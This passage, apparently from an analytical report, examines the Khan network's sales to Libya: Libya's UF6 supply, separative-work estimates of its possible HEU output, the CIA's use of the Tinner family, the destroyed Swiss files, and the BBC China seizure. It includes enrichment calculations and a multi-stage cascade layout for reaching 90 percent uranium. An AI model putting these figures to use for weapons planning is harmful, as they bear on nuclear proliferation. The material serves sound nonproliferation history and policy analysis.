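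Libya therefore had to get any UF6 it might use from abroad. A 1985 shipment from the Soviet Union held only 39 kilograms of uranium. The network delivered two small cylinders in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001, but the IAEA could not confirm their source. The agency's figures for the three cylinders add up to about 1.65 tonnes, which it rounded to 2. The large cylinder and one of the small ones held natural uranium. By August 2004, the IAEA had established that the other small one held depleted uranium with only 0.3 percent U-235.

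Libya first told inspectors that it had agreed with the network on 20 tonnes, but by 2008 the agency described that amount only as a possibility the two sides had explored.

### How many bombs the order could have made

The standard measure of enrichment is separative work, counted in separative work units (SWU). Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, gives the formula. A plant takes in F kilograms of uranium and turns it into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste. If f, p and w are the fractions of U-235 in the three streams, then

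separative work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x)).

V, called the value function, is defined so that a centrifuge's separative work does not depend on how enriched the gas inside it already is. A single number can then describe a machine wherever it is in a cascade.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium at 90 percent U-235 from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste. Neither uranium nor U-235 disappears on the way, so the amount of feed must be

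F = (p − w) / (f − w) = (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.25 kg

and the waste is one kilogram less, 217.25. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is therefore

1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

The result depends on how much U-235 the operator leaves in the waste. If the waste is 0.4 percent U-235, a kilogram of HEU takes less enrichment work but requires about 280 kilograms of natural uranium.

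Glaser estimates that a P-2, the Pakistani counterpart of the L-2, produces 5 to 6 SWU a year. *Iran Installing More Advanced Centrifuges at Natanz Pilot Enrichment Plant* (Albright and Shire, 2008) gives about 5. Ten thousand machines would produce 50,000 to 60,000 SWU a year, enough for roughly 260 to 310 kilograms of 90 percent HEU. At the 20 kilograms per weapon that Jones used in his estimates for Iran, that would be enough for 13 to 15 bombs a year.

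Albright and Hinderstein used a rounder figure of 200 SWU per kilogram to reach 250 kilograms and "more than 10 nuclear weapons annually". Iran Watch, a website on Iran's weapons programmes, estimates that making five weapons from natural uranium requires about 19,500 SWU, or 3,900 each, which again gives about 13 weapons a year for a plant of 50,000 SWU.

These are upper limits, because they assume that every machine runs all year and that the cascades waste no work. The plant's actual layout might also have been smaller. Glaser cites a South African court document that describes a Pakistani design, apparently proposed for Libya, with 5,832 centrifuges:

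| Step | Centrifuges | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Two parallel cascades | 3,936 | Natural uranium to 3.5% |
| Third cascade | 1,312 | 3.5% to 20% |
| Fourth cascade | 456 | 20% to 60% |
| Fifth cascade | 128 | 60% to 90% |

Two-thirds of the machines only enrich the uranium to 3.5 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, because that step takes most of the separative work. Glaser calculates that this layout would yield about 88 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year with the weaker P-1, enough for four bombs. With P-2s it would have yielded roughly twice as much.

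### How close Libya was

A plant of 10,000 L-2s working at 50,000 SWU a year would need about 57 tonnes of natural uranium annually, or 84 tonnes of UF6. Libya's 2 tonnes of UF6 would have lasted nine days and could have produced about 6 kilograms of HEU, less than a third of a bomb's worth. Even the 20 tonnes would have run out in under three months. Libya had enough yellowcake for 28 years but no way to turn it into UF6. The equipment its scientists requested in 1995 would have met at most about a third of the plant's demand.

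Libya would have needed only a fraction of the 10,000 L-2 centrifuges it ordered to make a first bomb. Twenty kilograms of HEU take about 3,900 SWU, which fewer than 800 L-2s could supply in a year under ideal conditions. Albright and Shire suggest about 1,200, which would produce more than enough. The shortage of rotors was therefore less severe than the size of the order suggests, since one delivery of a thousand or so might have been enough to start. But the first bomb would also have required about 6.5 tonnes of UF6, more than three times what Libya had.

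Even if Libya had completed all 220 L-1s and run them continuously at 2.5 SWU a year each, they would have needed about seven years to make 20 kilograms.

Libya would also have had to make the weapon itself. The network gave it the bomb documents in late 2001 or early 2002, but Libya said it had not even assessed whether they were credible. This surprised the IAEA, given how much Libya was spending on enrichment. Inspectors visited universities, missile workshops and other industrial sites but found no sign of weapons work.

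Albright and Hinderstein, who were assessing the quality of the drawings, thought them precise enough for Libya to make most of the warhead components with high confidence that they would work. The IAEA looked at the workshops and concluded in 2008 that Libya lacked the capabilities to design or manufacture the components. The warhead in the drawings also weighed about 500 kilograms and was too wide for Libya's Scud missiles.

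American officials were more alarmed in March 2004. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham and others thought that one more large shipment from the network in 2003 would have given Libya everything it needed to begin building bombs soon (Los Angeles Times, 2004). That is hard to reconcile with the inventory. The shipment would have had to include rotors and several tonnes of UF6, and Libya would still have had to assemble the machines, balance them and learn to run them as a cascade, then convert the HEU to metal and shape it. Albright and Hinderstein more plausibly estimated that Libya could have been making significant amounts of HEU by late in the decade if it had carried on and nobody had exposed the network.

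Their estimate assumes that Khan's people would have kept delivering and helping. Albright told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the network was ready to send experts to Libya when the programme ended. On this evidence, Libya was probably at least several years from a bomb even with the network's help. Without that help, it had little prospect of building one, because it had no L-2 rotors and no source of UF6, and its own centrifuge project had failed to produce a working machine in about a decade.

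## How intelligence services got inside the network

Western governments had been watching Khan for about 25 years when they arranged the seizure of the BBC China's cargo. For most of that time they watched him as a buyer for Pakistan, and they didn't grasp how much he was selling until around 2000. By 2003 the CIA had agents inside the supply chain, of whom the best known were the Tinners, a family of Swiss engineers.

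### What the services knew before 2003

The first chance to stop Khan came in the Netherlands in 1975, and former officials still disagree about whether the Americans asked the Dutch to let him go. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over the enrichment plant at Kahuta. It restored the aid after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because American weapons for the Afghan resistance went through Pakistan. It did not cut off aid again on nuclear grounds until 1990. American officials knew a good deal about Khan's purchases in the 1980s but had a strong reason not to press Pakistan about them.

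The most useful official account of the following years is the Butler Review (2004), a British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. It found that in the 1990s British intelligence had only scattered clues that Khan was discussing sales of nuclear technology. By early 2000 analysts understood that the clues all related to one international business. The table compares the conclusions of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, with the deliveries that Libya later declared.

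| Date | What the committee concluded | What the network delivered to Libya |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to at least one customer in the Middle East, probably Libya | 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more, in 1997 |
| September 2000 | The network was expanding to mass-produce parts for large cascades | Two L-2 centrifuges and two small cylinders of UF6, that same month |
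| March 2002 | Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had a production site in Malaysia | A large cylinder of UF6 in February 2001, and the bomb drawings in late 2001 or early 2002 |
| July 2002 | The network was central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons programme | L-2 parts in quantity, from December 2002 |

The committee therefore had a fair idea of the customer and the scale of the business three years before the seizure.

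The WMD Commission (2005), an American inquiry, concluded that US intelligence had correctly assessed what nuclear equipment Libya had obtained but had been less successful in judging how well Libya could use it. This was probably because the intelligence came from spying on suppliers, who know what they have shipped but may never learn that the customer left it in its boxes. The weakness helps explain why American officials in 2004 thought Libya was much closer to a bomb than its inventory suggests.

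CIA officials have described their methods only in general terms. In February 2004 George Tenet told an audience at Georgetown University that "operational daring" had got the agency into the network, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006), a blog post by the arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis. That June James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, described a patient effort lasting about ten years, with million-dollar offers to potential recruits and secret entries into buildings. Both men spoke while critics were attacking the agency for its errors about Iraq's weapons, and neither named an agent. Pavitt's ten years include a period when, on the British account, the services had little more than clues, so he was probably counting the years before the effort produced good access.

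### What the Tinners did for Khan

Friedrich Tinner had known Khan since the 1970s. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), which ended the criminal case against Tinner and his sons, is the fullest public record of their work on the Libyan order.

In late October 1998 Friedrich and his son Urs met Khan and Tahir, the network's coordinator in Dubai. According to the minutes, the Tinners agreed to provide training for installations called AN09 and AN19, and the group discussed buying machine tools that could make parts for 2,000 "machines" a year. Friedrich later admitted that the two numbers stood for nine and nineteen centrifuges, but insisted that nobody at the meeting had mentioned centrifuges. The family later built test modules for cascades of 9 and 19 machines and ordered electronic controls for a cascade of 64. Libya began to install three small cascades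 of these same sizes. Investigators also found a diagram on the computer of Friedrich's other son, Marco. It showed a plant with 5,832 centrifuges enriching uranium to 90 percent, and Friedrich had digitised it in December 2000. The design that surfaced in the South African case has the same number of machines.

Urs set up and ran the Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, the Dubai firm to which he later redirected a delivery from Malaysia. At this training workshop, he taught technicians and scanned centrifuge drawings. He then oversaw production at SCOPE, the Malaysian factory. Marco handled the paperwork and the money. Friedrich contributed his knowledge of vacuum valves and the equipment that feeds UF6 into a cascade, and the family agreed to make 1,382 valves for the plant. Tahir had them use code names. Marco's was apparently Garfield, although he said others used it too, and Khan's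 was Patlu.

Between 1996 and October 2002, the Tinners and their companies received 22.5 million Swiss francs for orders from Tahir and passed about 9.3 million of it on to suppliers.

All three played down what they had known. Urs told German investigators that he first suspected Libya was involved when a trainee electrician let slip that he lived there. Marco wrote in prison that he could have assumed from 1999 or 2000 that Tahir's orders concerned sensitive nuclear goods, but that only the Americans confirmed that Libya was the customer. The judges had no doubt that the family acted deliberately, mainly because the family knew that Khan's uranium had gone into the bombs Pakistan tested in May 1998.

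People in these positions could have told an intelligence service a great deal about drawings, parts, payments and consignments leaving Malaysia and Dubai, but they would have known less about the rest of the business. The court found that they worked almost entirely under Tahir and had no contact with the Libyan government. A German centrifuge expert testified that their work did not go beyond small plants for testing and training.

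### When they began to work for the CIA

The best-known account is Broad and Sanger's *In Nuclear Net's Undoing, a Web of Shadowy Deals*, which the New York Times published in August 2008. According to a summary in Dawn, the CIA recruited Urs in 2000, and he eventually persuaded his father and brother to join him. Unnamed officials told the Times that the agency paid the family $10 million over four years, some of it in a suitcase full of cash.

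Friedrich gave the Swiss court a different account, saying that he alone had made the first contact, and that he had later told his sons and expected them to take part. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, report that the family signed a contract dated 18 June 2003 with Big Black River Technologies, a CIA front company, for one million dollars. The agency also paid them a daily rate and fees for special tasks. Urs did not contradict his father but mostly refused to discuss the CIA.

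The Swiss authorities used the June 2003 date. The investigating magistrate, Andreas Müller, said in 2010 that the Tinners had worked for the CIA since that month, according to Swissinfo's *Magistrate recommends nuclear smuggling charges*, and the charges against them cover only the period up to 18 June. Neither independently confirms Friedrich's story. The judges explained that prosecutors had limited the period because the government had destroyed the files on the cooperation, and that the Tinners received the benefit of the doubt from that date. A contract also proves only when the parties signed it, and Urs could have been talking to the agency earlier.

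The money is easier to reconcile with Friedrich's version. Marco said the Americans paid $1 million in cash and $250,000 later, plus expenses and the cost of some valves. The judges counted 25.6 million francs in total income, all but about 3 million of it from Tahir. The officials' figure of $10 million would have been well over 10 million francs at the time, so either it was too high or much of the money went somewhere the Swiss could not see. The latter is possible because the United States gave the Swiss no legal assistance and most of the accounting records are gone.

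An earlier start to their work for the CIA would have helped the family in court, since they could have claimed to be working against Khan while they were equipping the Malaysian factory. They made no such claim, but the CIA would have had reason to discourage it, because an earlier start would mean that its agents had spent years building up centrifuge production for a hostile state.

How much credit the Tinners deserve depends on when they started helping the services. British analysts knew about production in Malaysia by March 2002. If the family started in June 2003, another source had already led the services to Dubai and Malaysia, and the Tinners added detail and warning of shipments. If Urs started in 2000, he may have been the source of much of what the British committee knew. The June 2003 contract is documented. The claim of earlier recruitment comes from unnamed officials, and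 no public document rules it out.

Accounts of how the family came to work with the CIA also differ. A 2010 report by Albright and his colleague Paul Brannan states that the CIA most likely "forced" the family to turn on Khan, according to Swissinfo's *Lessons not yet learned in Tinner nuclear case*. Urs has confirmed on Swiss television that the agency approached him, which is hard to reconcile with his father's claim to have approached the agency first.

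### What they are said to have supplied

Urs said in a documentary broadcast in January 2009 that he had tipped off American intelligence about the centrifuge parts bound for Libya, according to Dawn. Lewis repeats a fuller account from Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, in which the CIA coordinated the seizure with Urs's departure from Malaysia, and Urs took his personnel file and a hard disk of technical drawings with him. The German magazine Der Spiegel had reported in February 2005 that both were missing, and that the Malaysians thought he wanted to disappear without a trace. Focus, also a German magazine, reported that investigators had found papers of his that "only make sense if they were written for an intelligence service". Lewis considered the story broadly confirmed, though he complained that Suskind cited almost no sources.

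Albright and Rietz report that the agency also paid the Tinners for specialised valves that they had made for Khan's network and could no longer sell. Marco complained at the trial that the agency had not paid in full. At the price on one of the family's invoices, the whole order would have been worth up to three million francs.

A later case suggests that Marco kept ordering enrichment equipment after he had signed with the CIA. According to the Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *Urteil vom 12. November 2014* (2014), prosecutors accused an engineer of redesigning the controls for a cascade of 64 centrifuges at Marco's request, so that each machine's valves and motor could be operated separately. They said the work ran from 19 June 2003, the day after the contract, to 11 September. The engineer's lawyer argued that the government had destroyed Skype messages that could have cleared his client.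 The court acquitted the engineer and awarded him 35,000 francs in compensation, as Swissinfo reported in *Tinner assistant acquitted in nuclear smuggling case*. The public record does not show why Marco would have placed the order. He may have wanted to keep Tahir from becoming suspicious, or the CIA may have wanted the order placed.

The evidence for sabotage is weaker. According to Dawn's summary, the New York Times reported that the Tinners helped the CIA send sabotaged nuclear equipment to Libya and Iran. Focus had reported in November 2005 that seven vacuum pumps made by the German company Pfeiffer, and sold to American national laboratories in 2000, had ended up in Iran and Libya, possibly with the Tinners' help. In The New Republic, the journalist Eli Lake later combined these reports with remarks by Albright. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake’s New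 Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* said that Albright had never linked the Tinners to the laboratories' pumps, and that neither he nor his institute knew whether the family had been involved. A senior official close to the IAEA had told the institute that the pump that reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz went through a trading company in Dubai.

The institute accepted that sabotage had taken place, and complained that the Swiss affair had tipped off Iran to it. But it thought people often exaggerated the Tinners' role, frequently with the family's encouragement, to help them avoid prosecution. The Swiss judges wrote that without the files it remained open whether, and how far, the Tinners had helped to expose Libya's programme or even to hinder it by "sabotage".

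CIA spokesman Mark Mansfield declined to comment on the family in AFP's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs* (2008), but called the disruption of the network "a genuine and very significant intelligence success".

### The destroyed files

German police arrested Urs Tinner in October 2004, and the Swiss opened their own criminal case five days later. The Bush administration had already vouched for the Tinners in private meetings with Swiss officials. As evidence of smuggling accumulated, more senior Americans intervened. According to Swissinfo, those who appealed to the Swiss not to investigate CIA officers who had worked on Swiss soil included FBI director Robert Mueller, Defence Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Spying for a foreign government is a crime in Switzerland, but prosecuting it requires the Swiss government's permission. In August 2007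 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, refused permission.

On 14 November 2007 the council secretly ordered the police to destroy the material seized from the family while the IAEA observed. Albright and Rietz put it at about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. The justice minister argued that the files, which included designs for nuclear warheads, were too dangerous to keep. He also noted that the Americans were pressing the Swiss to either hand over the data or destroy it. *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (Physics Today, 2008) reports that former Bush officials told the New York Times the purpose had less to do with terrorists than with hiding the family's link to the CIA. Both motives are plausible, but the warhead designs alone would not explain why the government also destroyed papers about bookkeeping and contacts with American agents.

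The destruction affected more than the trial. Dawn reported that analysts who studied the network feared the Swiss had made its other customers harder to trace.

Some of the evidence survived. In December 2008 the prosecutor found a copy of the federal police's final report in an archive, with 39 binders of attachments, and other governments and the IAEA held further copies. A parliamentary oversight committee concluded in January 2009 that the order to destroy the files had been disproportionate. The Swiss Parliament's *Fall Tinner*, a list of official documents on the case, records that the investigating magistrates searched the offices of the federal police that July. Müller accused the government of having "massively interfered in the wheels of justice" and said it had also told the federal criminal police not to cooperate with him.

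### The plea bargain

Prosecutors charged the Tinner family in December 2011 under a shortened procedure. The Tinners had agreed to plead guilty, and the procedure capped prison terms at five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Indict Family for Nuclear Smuggling*. The court accepted the plea deal on 25 September 2012.

| | Sentence | Time already spent in custody |
|---|---|---|
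| Friedrich | 24 months, suspended, and a fine | About 5 months |
| Marco | 41 months and a fine | September 2005 to January 2009, over 40 months |
| Urs | 50 months | October 2004 to December 2008, over 50 months |

Marco's sentence was 41 months (3.4 years), according to the judgment and press reports such as DW's *Swiss court ends nuclear puzzle* (2012). That matches his time in custody, so Albright and Rietz's figure of 2.4 years is evidently a slip. Neither son had to return to prison.

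The judges thought the terms too lenient. They wrote that if prison had been the only penalty, about five years would have been right, and clearly more for Friedrich, who had drawn his sons into the business. They accepted the bargain because they saw a high risk that a full trial would end in an acquittal or run out of time.

The judges also refused to reduce the Tinners' sentences for their work with the CIA. Under Swiss law, a defendant who has tried to undo his crime can expect a lighter sentence, but only if he acted voluntarily and unselfishly. The Tinners had taken money, had not gone to the Swiss police, and had committed a further offence by working for a foreign service. When the judges asked Friedrich why he had not informed the Swiss authorities, he said the matter had been "in good hands" with the Americans.

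According to Albright and Rietz, the court thought the family acted mainly out of fear of what would happen if they refused, but also wanted money when Tahir was slow to pay. Tahir's recorded payments end in October 2002, eight months before the contract, which fits the second motive. But the judges were working from bank records and the family's evasive answers, without the files that might have recorded the recruitment. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that Swiss officials destroyed the remaining copies in 2013, except for a few documents on enrichment that the IAEA asked to keep.

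### Whether to watch or to act

According to the Butler Review, British ministers put off action so that the agencies could find out how far the network reached and learn more about the nuclear programmes of its other customers. They eventually judged that Khan's activities had become too dangerous to let continue.

The network's history supports their reasoning. Tahir could move the work on aluminium parts from Turkey to Malaysia when he needed to, so closing one workshop would have delayed him and warned everyone else. President Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory's leadership in 2001, after years of American complaints, but the business carried on through Dubai. Courts were an uncertain alternative. Dutch prosecutions in the 1980s had ended in acquittals or light penalties, Malaysian law did not control the parts SCOPE made, and Albright's institute found that Switzerland had "demonstrated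 little willingness" before 2004 to stop Khan's agents there. The institute thought the CIA probably believed it had to work in Switzerland without telling the Swiss.

But the network kept selling while the services watched. Libya received its UF6, the bomb drawings and the L-2 parts after the British committee had identified it as the probable customer. This criticism is stronger for the 1970s and 1980s. If the Americans did ask the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that they could learn more, that gave him time to build Pakistan's enrichment programme and then the business that supplied Iran.

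Defenders of the operation can argue that the L-2 parts did little harm without rotors. The services had some grounds for patience if they knew which parts were missing. But the WMD Commission's finding suggests that the Americans judged Libya's progress poorly, and the rotors might still have arrived. If equipment was sabotaged, waiting would have been safer, but the public evidence is too thin to show by how much.

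A government can seize a shipment of casings or count the boxes afterwards, but it cannot know how many copies of a drawing file exist. Albright and Rietz wrote in 2012 that the Tinners were suspected of still having centrifuge and weapon designs.

Albright and Rietz judge that recruiting the family was far more successful than the later American effort to protect them from prosecution. They still recommend that law enforcement officials, diplomats and political leaders, as well as intelligence chiefs, approve any such operation, and that governments use other methods where those can work. It is hard to see which other method would have stopped the factory in Malaysia in 2000. The case for acting before the bomb drawings reached Libya was stronger, but the public record does not show whether the services knew that Khan was about to send them.

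## The Malaysian factory and the seizure of the BBC China cargo

The parts that the services seized in October 2003 came from SCOPE, a machine shop with about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. The fullest account of the factory is the Royal Malaysia Police report of 20 February 2004. CIA and MI6 officers had asked the police for help on 10 November 2003, five weeks after the seizure, and the prime minister ordered an investigation three days later. The police had SCOPE's records and spoke to its staff, so their report is a good source on what the factory did, but it is weaker on what the managers knew because the prime minister's son, Kamaluddin Abdullah, was a major shareholder in SCOPE's parent company.

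### A factory built for one customer

SCOPE was originally called Prisma Wibawa and had no production facility. In 2001 Tahir, the network's coordinator in Dubai, proposed that it make components for the petroleum and gas industry. On 4 December that year it became a subsidiary of Scomi Group, an oil-services company. According to Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark*, Scomi set up the subsidiary specifically for Tahir's order. Malaysiakini also cited a New York Times report that Tahir had been friends with Kamaluddin since the mid-1990s and had acquired a stake in Scomi through his Malaysian wife, who later gave it up.

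The network had started planning the factory earlier. Police found a note dated 10 March 2001 that recommended equipment for it, including a Cincinnati Hawk 150 machining centre. The note was apparently signed by Peter Griffin, the British engineer who planned Libya's machine shop. Tahir told police that Griffin proved unsuitable, so he recommended Urs Tinner, who became SCOPE's full-time technical consultant in April 2002 and installed a Hawk 150. Tinner brought in computer-controlled machine tools from Britain and France. Local agents supplied only a saw and a tool grinder.

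The customer's people chose the machines, the metal and the designs, while SCOPE provided the premises, the workers and a respectable name. A company that only needed oil-industry parts could have sent its drawings to an existing workshop. SCOPE's managers could see that the arrangement was unusual, whatever they thought the parts were for.

### Ordinary aluminium

SCOPE's components included stationary parts such as casings, flanges, spacers and molecular pumps (grooved sleeves that help preserve the vacuum around the rotor).

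To fill the order, SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of round aluminium bars and tubes from Bikar Metal, the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. That comes to 30 kilograms for each of the 10,000 centrifuges Libya had ordered. The metal was 6061 and 6082, two common structural alloys. In their usual hardened forms they have a tensile strength of about 0.3 billion newtons per square metre, well below the 0.46 billion at which the Nuclear Suppliers Group begins to control aluminium. Stationary parts do not have to withstand spinning as a rotor does, so the network could make them from this weaker metal, which it could buy without a licence.

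The cover story about oil and gas equipment was plausible for a subsidiary of an oil-services group. The staff saw only separate components. As soon as each one was finished, Tinner took back his drawings and erased the copies on the factory's computers. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this because engineering customers often guard their designs. When he departed in October 2003, he left behind a manual lathe, built in Switzerland in 1948, that nobody had ever used.

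The machinists' failure to recognise the parts proves little against them, since Malaysia's nuclear experts could not confidently identify them from photographs either.

### Through Dubai

SCOPE sent the last of its four consignments to Dubai in August 2003. The police report lists Aryash Trading Company as the recipient of all four, but SCOPE named Gulf Technical Industries, according to the Taipei Times in 2008. The police describe only one delivery note to Gulf Technical. It was for the goods that Tinner redirected and dates from August 2002, four months before the first of these consignments. None of the documents that police found in Malaysia recorded a delivery to Libya.

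Tahir arranged the onward shipment from Dubai. The network normally repackaged goods there, but it left these parts in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo and relied on false or missing paperwork instead. American officials said the ship's manifest did not list the cargo, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003). A customs officer checking documents would have seen nothing suspicious, but anyone who opened a container could have identified the manufacturer from the logo.

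British intelligence had known about a production site in Malaysia since at least March 2002. The boxes gave the CIA and MI6 physical evidence they could take to the Malaysian police without revealing how much they already knew. According to RUSI's commentary, the seizure as a whole gave the US and British governments proof of Khan's trade that they could show to others while protecting their sources.

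### The diversion to Taranto

The ship was the BBC China, a German-owned freighter. According to HeraldNet, American and British intelligence agencies discovered in late September that it was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004) reports that the agencies learned of the shipment before it left the Gulf. If so, they let the ship sail, perhaps because stopping it in Dubai would have required help from the Emirates and might have alerted Tahir.

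The Americans asked the German government and the ship's owner, which DW names as BBC Chartering and Logistic of Hamburg, for help. The company, which US officials called "extremely cooperative", helped them divert the ship shortly after it passed through the Suez Canal, less than two days from Libya. A US Navy ship escorted it to Taranto, in southern Italy.

The ship reached Taranto on 4 October 2003. According to one account repeated in RUSI's commentary, American and Italian authorities gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. US military trucks then took five containers to a guarded, unmarked warehouse. The governments involved kept the operation secret until the end of December, when the Wall Street Journal reported it.

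The Malaysian police listed the parts that had SCOPE's logo on their boxes:

| Component | Part number | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Casing | 4 | 2,208 |
| Molecular pump | 5 | 2,208 |
| Top spacer | 6 | 608 |
| Positioner | 8 | 10,549 |
| Top end | 9 | 1,680 |
| Crash ring | 12 | 2,208 |
| Stationary tube | 59 | 1,056 |
| Clamp holder | 73 | 400 |
| Flange | 77 | 4,525 |
| **Total** | | **25,442** |

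The police did not give a total, but their figures add up to 25,442, which is close to the 25,000 reported by the Taipei Times. The police introduced the list as "several items", so the containers may have held other parts.

A centrifuge has one casing, so the cargo had enough casings for 2,208 machines, a little over a fifth of Libya's order. The matching numbers of pumps and crash rings suggest that the network was shipping some parts in sets. The 10,549 positioners would be enough for the whole order if each machine takes one, but the police did not say how many it takes. The part numbers run up to 77, which is consistent with an L-2 centrifuge having about 100 different components. The seizure amounted to about 2.5 percent of the million or so parts that Libya needed.

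US officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, but SCOPE's whole contract was worth about $3.4 million, and the cargo was only part of what the company had made. The officials may have been estimating what Libya was paying Khan, or including goods from other suppliers. Otherwise their figure was far too high.

### Why the owner's consent mattered

On the open sea, only the country whose flag a ship flies generally has authority over it, and another country's navy usually needs that country's permission to board. RUSI's commentary and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation in Washington, both describe the BBC China as a German ship, but it appears to have flown the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. If so, the German government had influence over the owner but no legal authority over the ship at sea. The owner could tell the captain to change course,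 so nobody had to board the ship by force.

At Taranto the ship came under Italian jurisdiction. The Center explains that authorities can stop a vessel for a customs violation and seize its cargo on the same grounds. Carrying unlisted goods would be one such violation, but US officials did not say which Italian law applied.

If the owner had refused, the Americans would have had less than two days to get permission from the flag state. They could also have boarded without permission, at the risk of a legal dispute that would have made the operation public. If Italy had refused, they would have needed another friendly port nearby, because heavy containers are difficult to remove from a freighter at sea. Otherwise the parts would have reached Libya.

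If the cargo had not been seized, Libya still could not have enriched uranium with the centrifuge parts, because it had no L-2 rotors. More immediately, the British and American negotiators already in secret talks with Libya would have had no captured cargo to use as evidence.

The operation therefore depended on a cooperative shipping company. The United States has since tried to make it easier to act when a ship's owner refuses. Boese reported in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, in Arms Control Today, that by June 2005 Washington had agreements with Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Panama and Croatia that speed up permission to stop and search ships. Panama and Liberia have the most foreign vessels on their registers.

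### The container that got through

The authorities at Taranto missed at least one container. The IAEA wrote in a footnote to its May 2004 report that a container of L-2 components from the BBC China had reached Libya in March 2004. Libya had already renounced its weapons programme, so it told the agency about the container, which was then shipped out of the country.

Tahir may have told the Malaysian police what was in the missed container. He said the BBC China had also carried "aluminum casting and dynamo" from Günes Cire, the Turkish businessman, for Libya's machine shop. The IAEA described the container's contents as centrifuge parts, which does not quite match. But Turkish workshops were assembling centrifuge motors for the Libyan order, and Tahir may have meant these by "dynamo".

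Tahir said that two weeks after the seizure, he sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya through Dubai for another Turkish supplier, Selim Alguadis. They arrived without trouble.

The Malaysian police wrote that the action against the BBC China should be "viewed with scepticism", because the authorities had stopped goods made in Malaysia while Turkish goods got through. A simpler explanation is that the intelligence services knew more about SCOPE than about the Turkish suppliers. The Tinners were working for the CIA by June 2003, and Urs was still at the factory until October. He was well placed to know what SCOPE had shipped, but he would have known much less about goods that Turkish suppliers sent directly through Tahir.

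The container numbers given to the captain would have let the searchers find particular containers quickly and quietly, without checking everything on board. This method would miss any container their informants did not know about. A search at Taranto also could not affect equipment that was still elsewhere, such as the plant's piping in South Africa.

### Whether the Proliferation Security Initiative deserves the credit

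President George W. Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003, less than five months before the seizure. Under this voluntary arrangement, governments cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods by sea, land and air. It has no formal organisation and gives its members no new legal powers. Germany and Italy were both members.

When the seizure became public, US officials called it the initiative's first interdiction. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms-control official, made similar claims that year. Rice repeated the claim as Secretary of State in May 2005 and wrongly said the cargo had come from North Korea.

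John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, disagreed. He told Arms Control Today in May 2005 that the operation was "separate" from the initiative and had grown out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network. A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was "in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation". Wolf's account is more credible because he had no obvious reason to play down the initiative, which he called "very important" if governments made it work.

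Kerr (2006), an analyst at the Arms Control Association, argued that the seizure was not a PSI operation, citing Ron Suskind's account that Urs Tinner had told the CIA about the shipment. This is weaker evidence than Wolf's statement, because PSI was meant to help countries act on intelligence, and an operation that began with a CIA informant could still have been part of it. It matters more whether PSI changed what Germany and Italy did. Boese points out that Germany had stopped proliferation shipments before PSI existed.

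The administration soon became more careful. Four days after her North Korea remark, Rice said only that the initiative had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman acknowledged that "other efforts" had contributed. Stephen Rademaker, the assistant secretary for arms control, argued that no one could say whether an operation among member states was a PSI operation, and that the question was irrelevant.

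The initiative may well have made the German and Italian governments quicker to help, but Wolf's description of the seizure as a separate operation fits the public record best. Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* reports that when the US government gave foreign officials five examples of PSI interdictions in May 2008, the first dated from February 2005. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation nevertheless included the BBC China among the initiative's successes. If nobody can tell whether an interdiction belongs to the initiative, a successful interdiction is poor evidence that the initiative works.

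### SCOPE cleared, its executives sanctioned

The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know the parts were for centrifuges and thought Tahir's order was legitimate. They also concluded that the company had broken no law, because neither Malaysian law nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty controlled the components and Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol.

The police added that the protocol would not have applied in any case, because SCOPE had made basic dual-use components and could not make a complete centrifuge. That argument is doubtful, because casings specially designed for enrichment centrifuges are themselves on both the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List and the protocol's list of equipment. A company in one of the group's member states would have needed a licence to export such casings.

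Most of the police's reasons concern the law or the appearance of the parts. They are stronger evidence for the machinists' innocence than for the managers', because the managers had accepted a contract in which the customer supplied nearly everything. The strongest point in the managers' favour is that Tahir and Tinner concealed what the parts were for and took away the drawings. No Malaysian court examined the question. The authorities detained Tahir in May 2004 under the Internal Security Act, which allowed indefinite detention without trial, and released him in June 2008, after SCOPE had closed.

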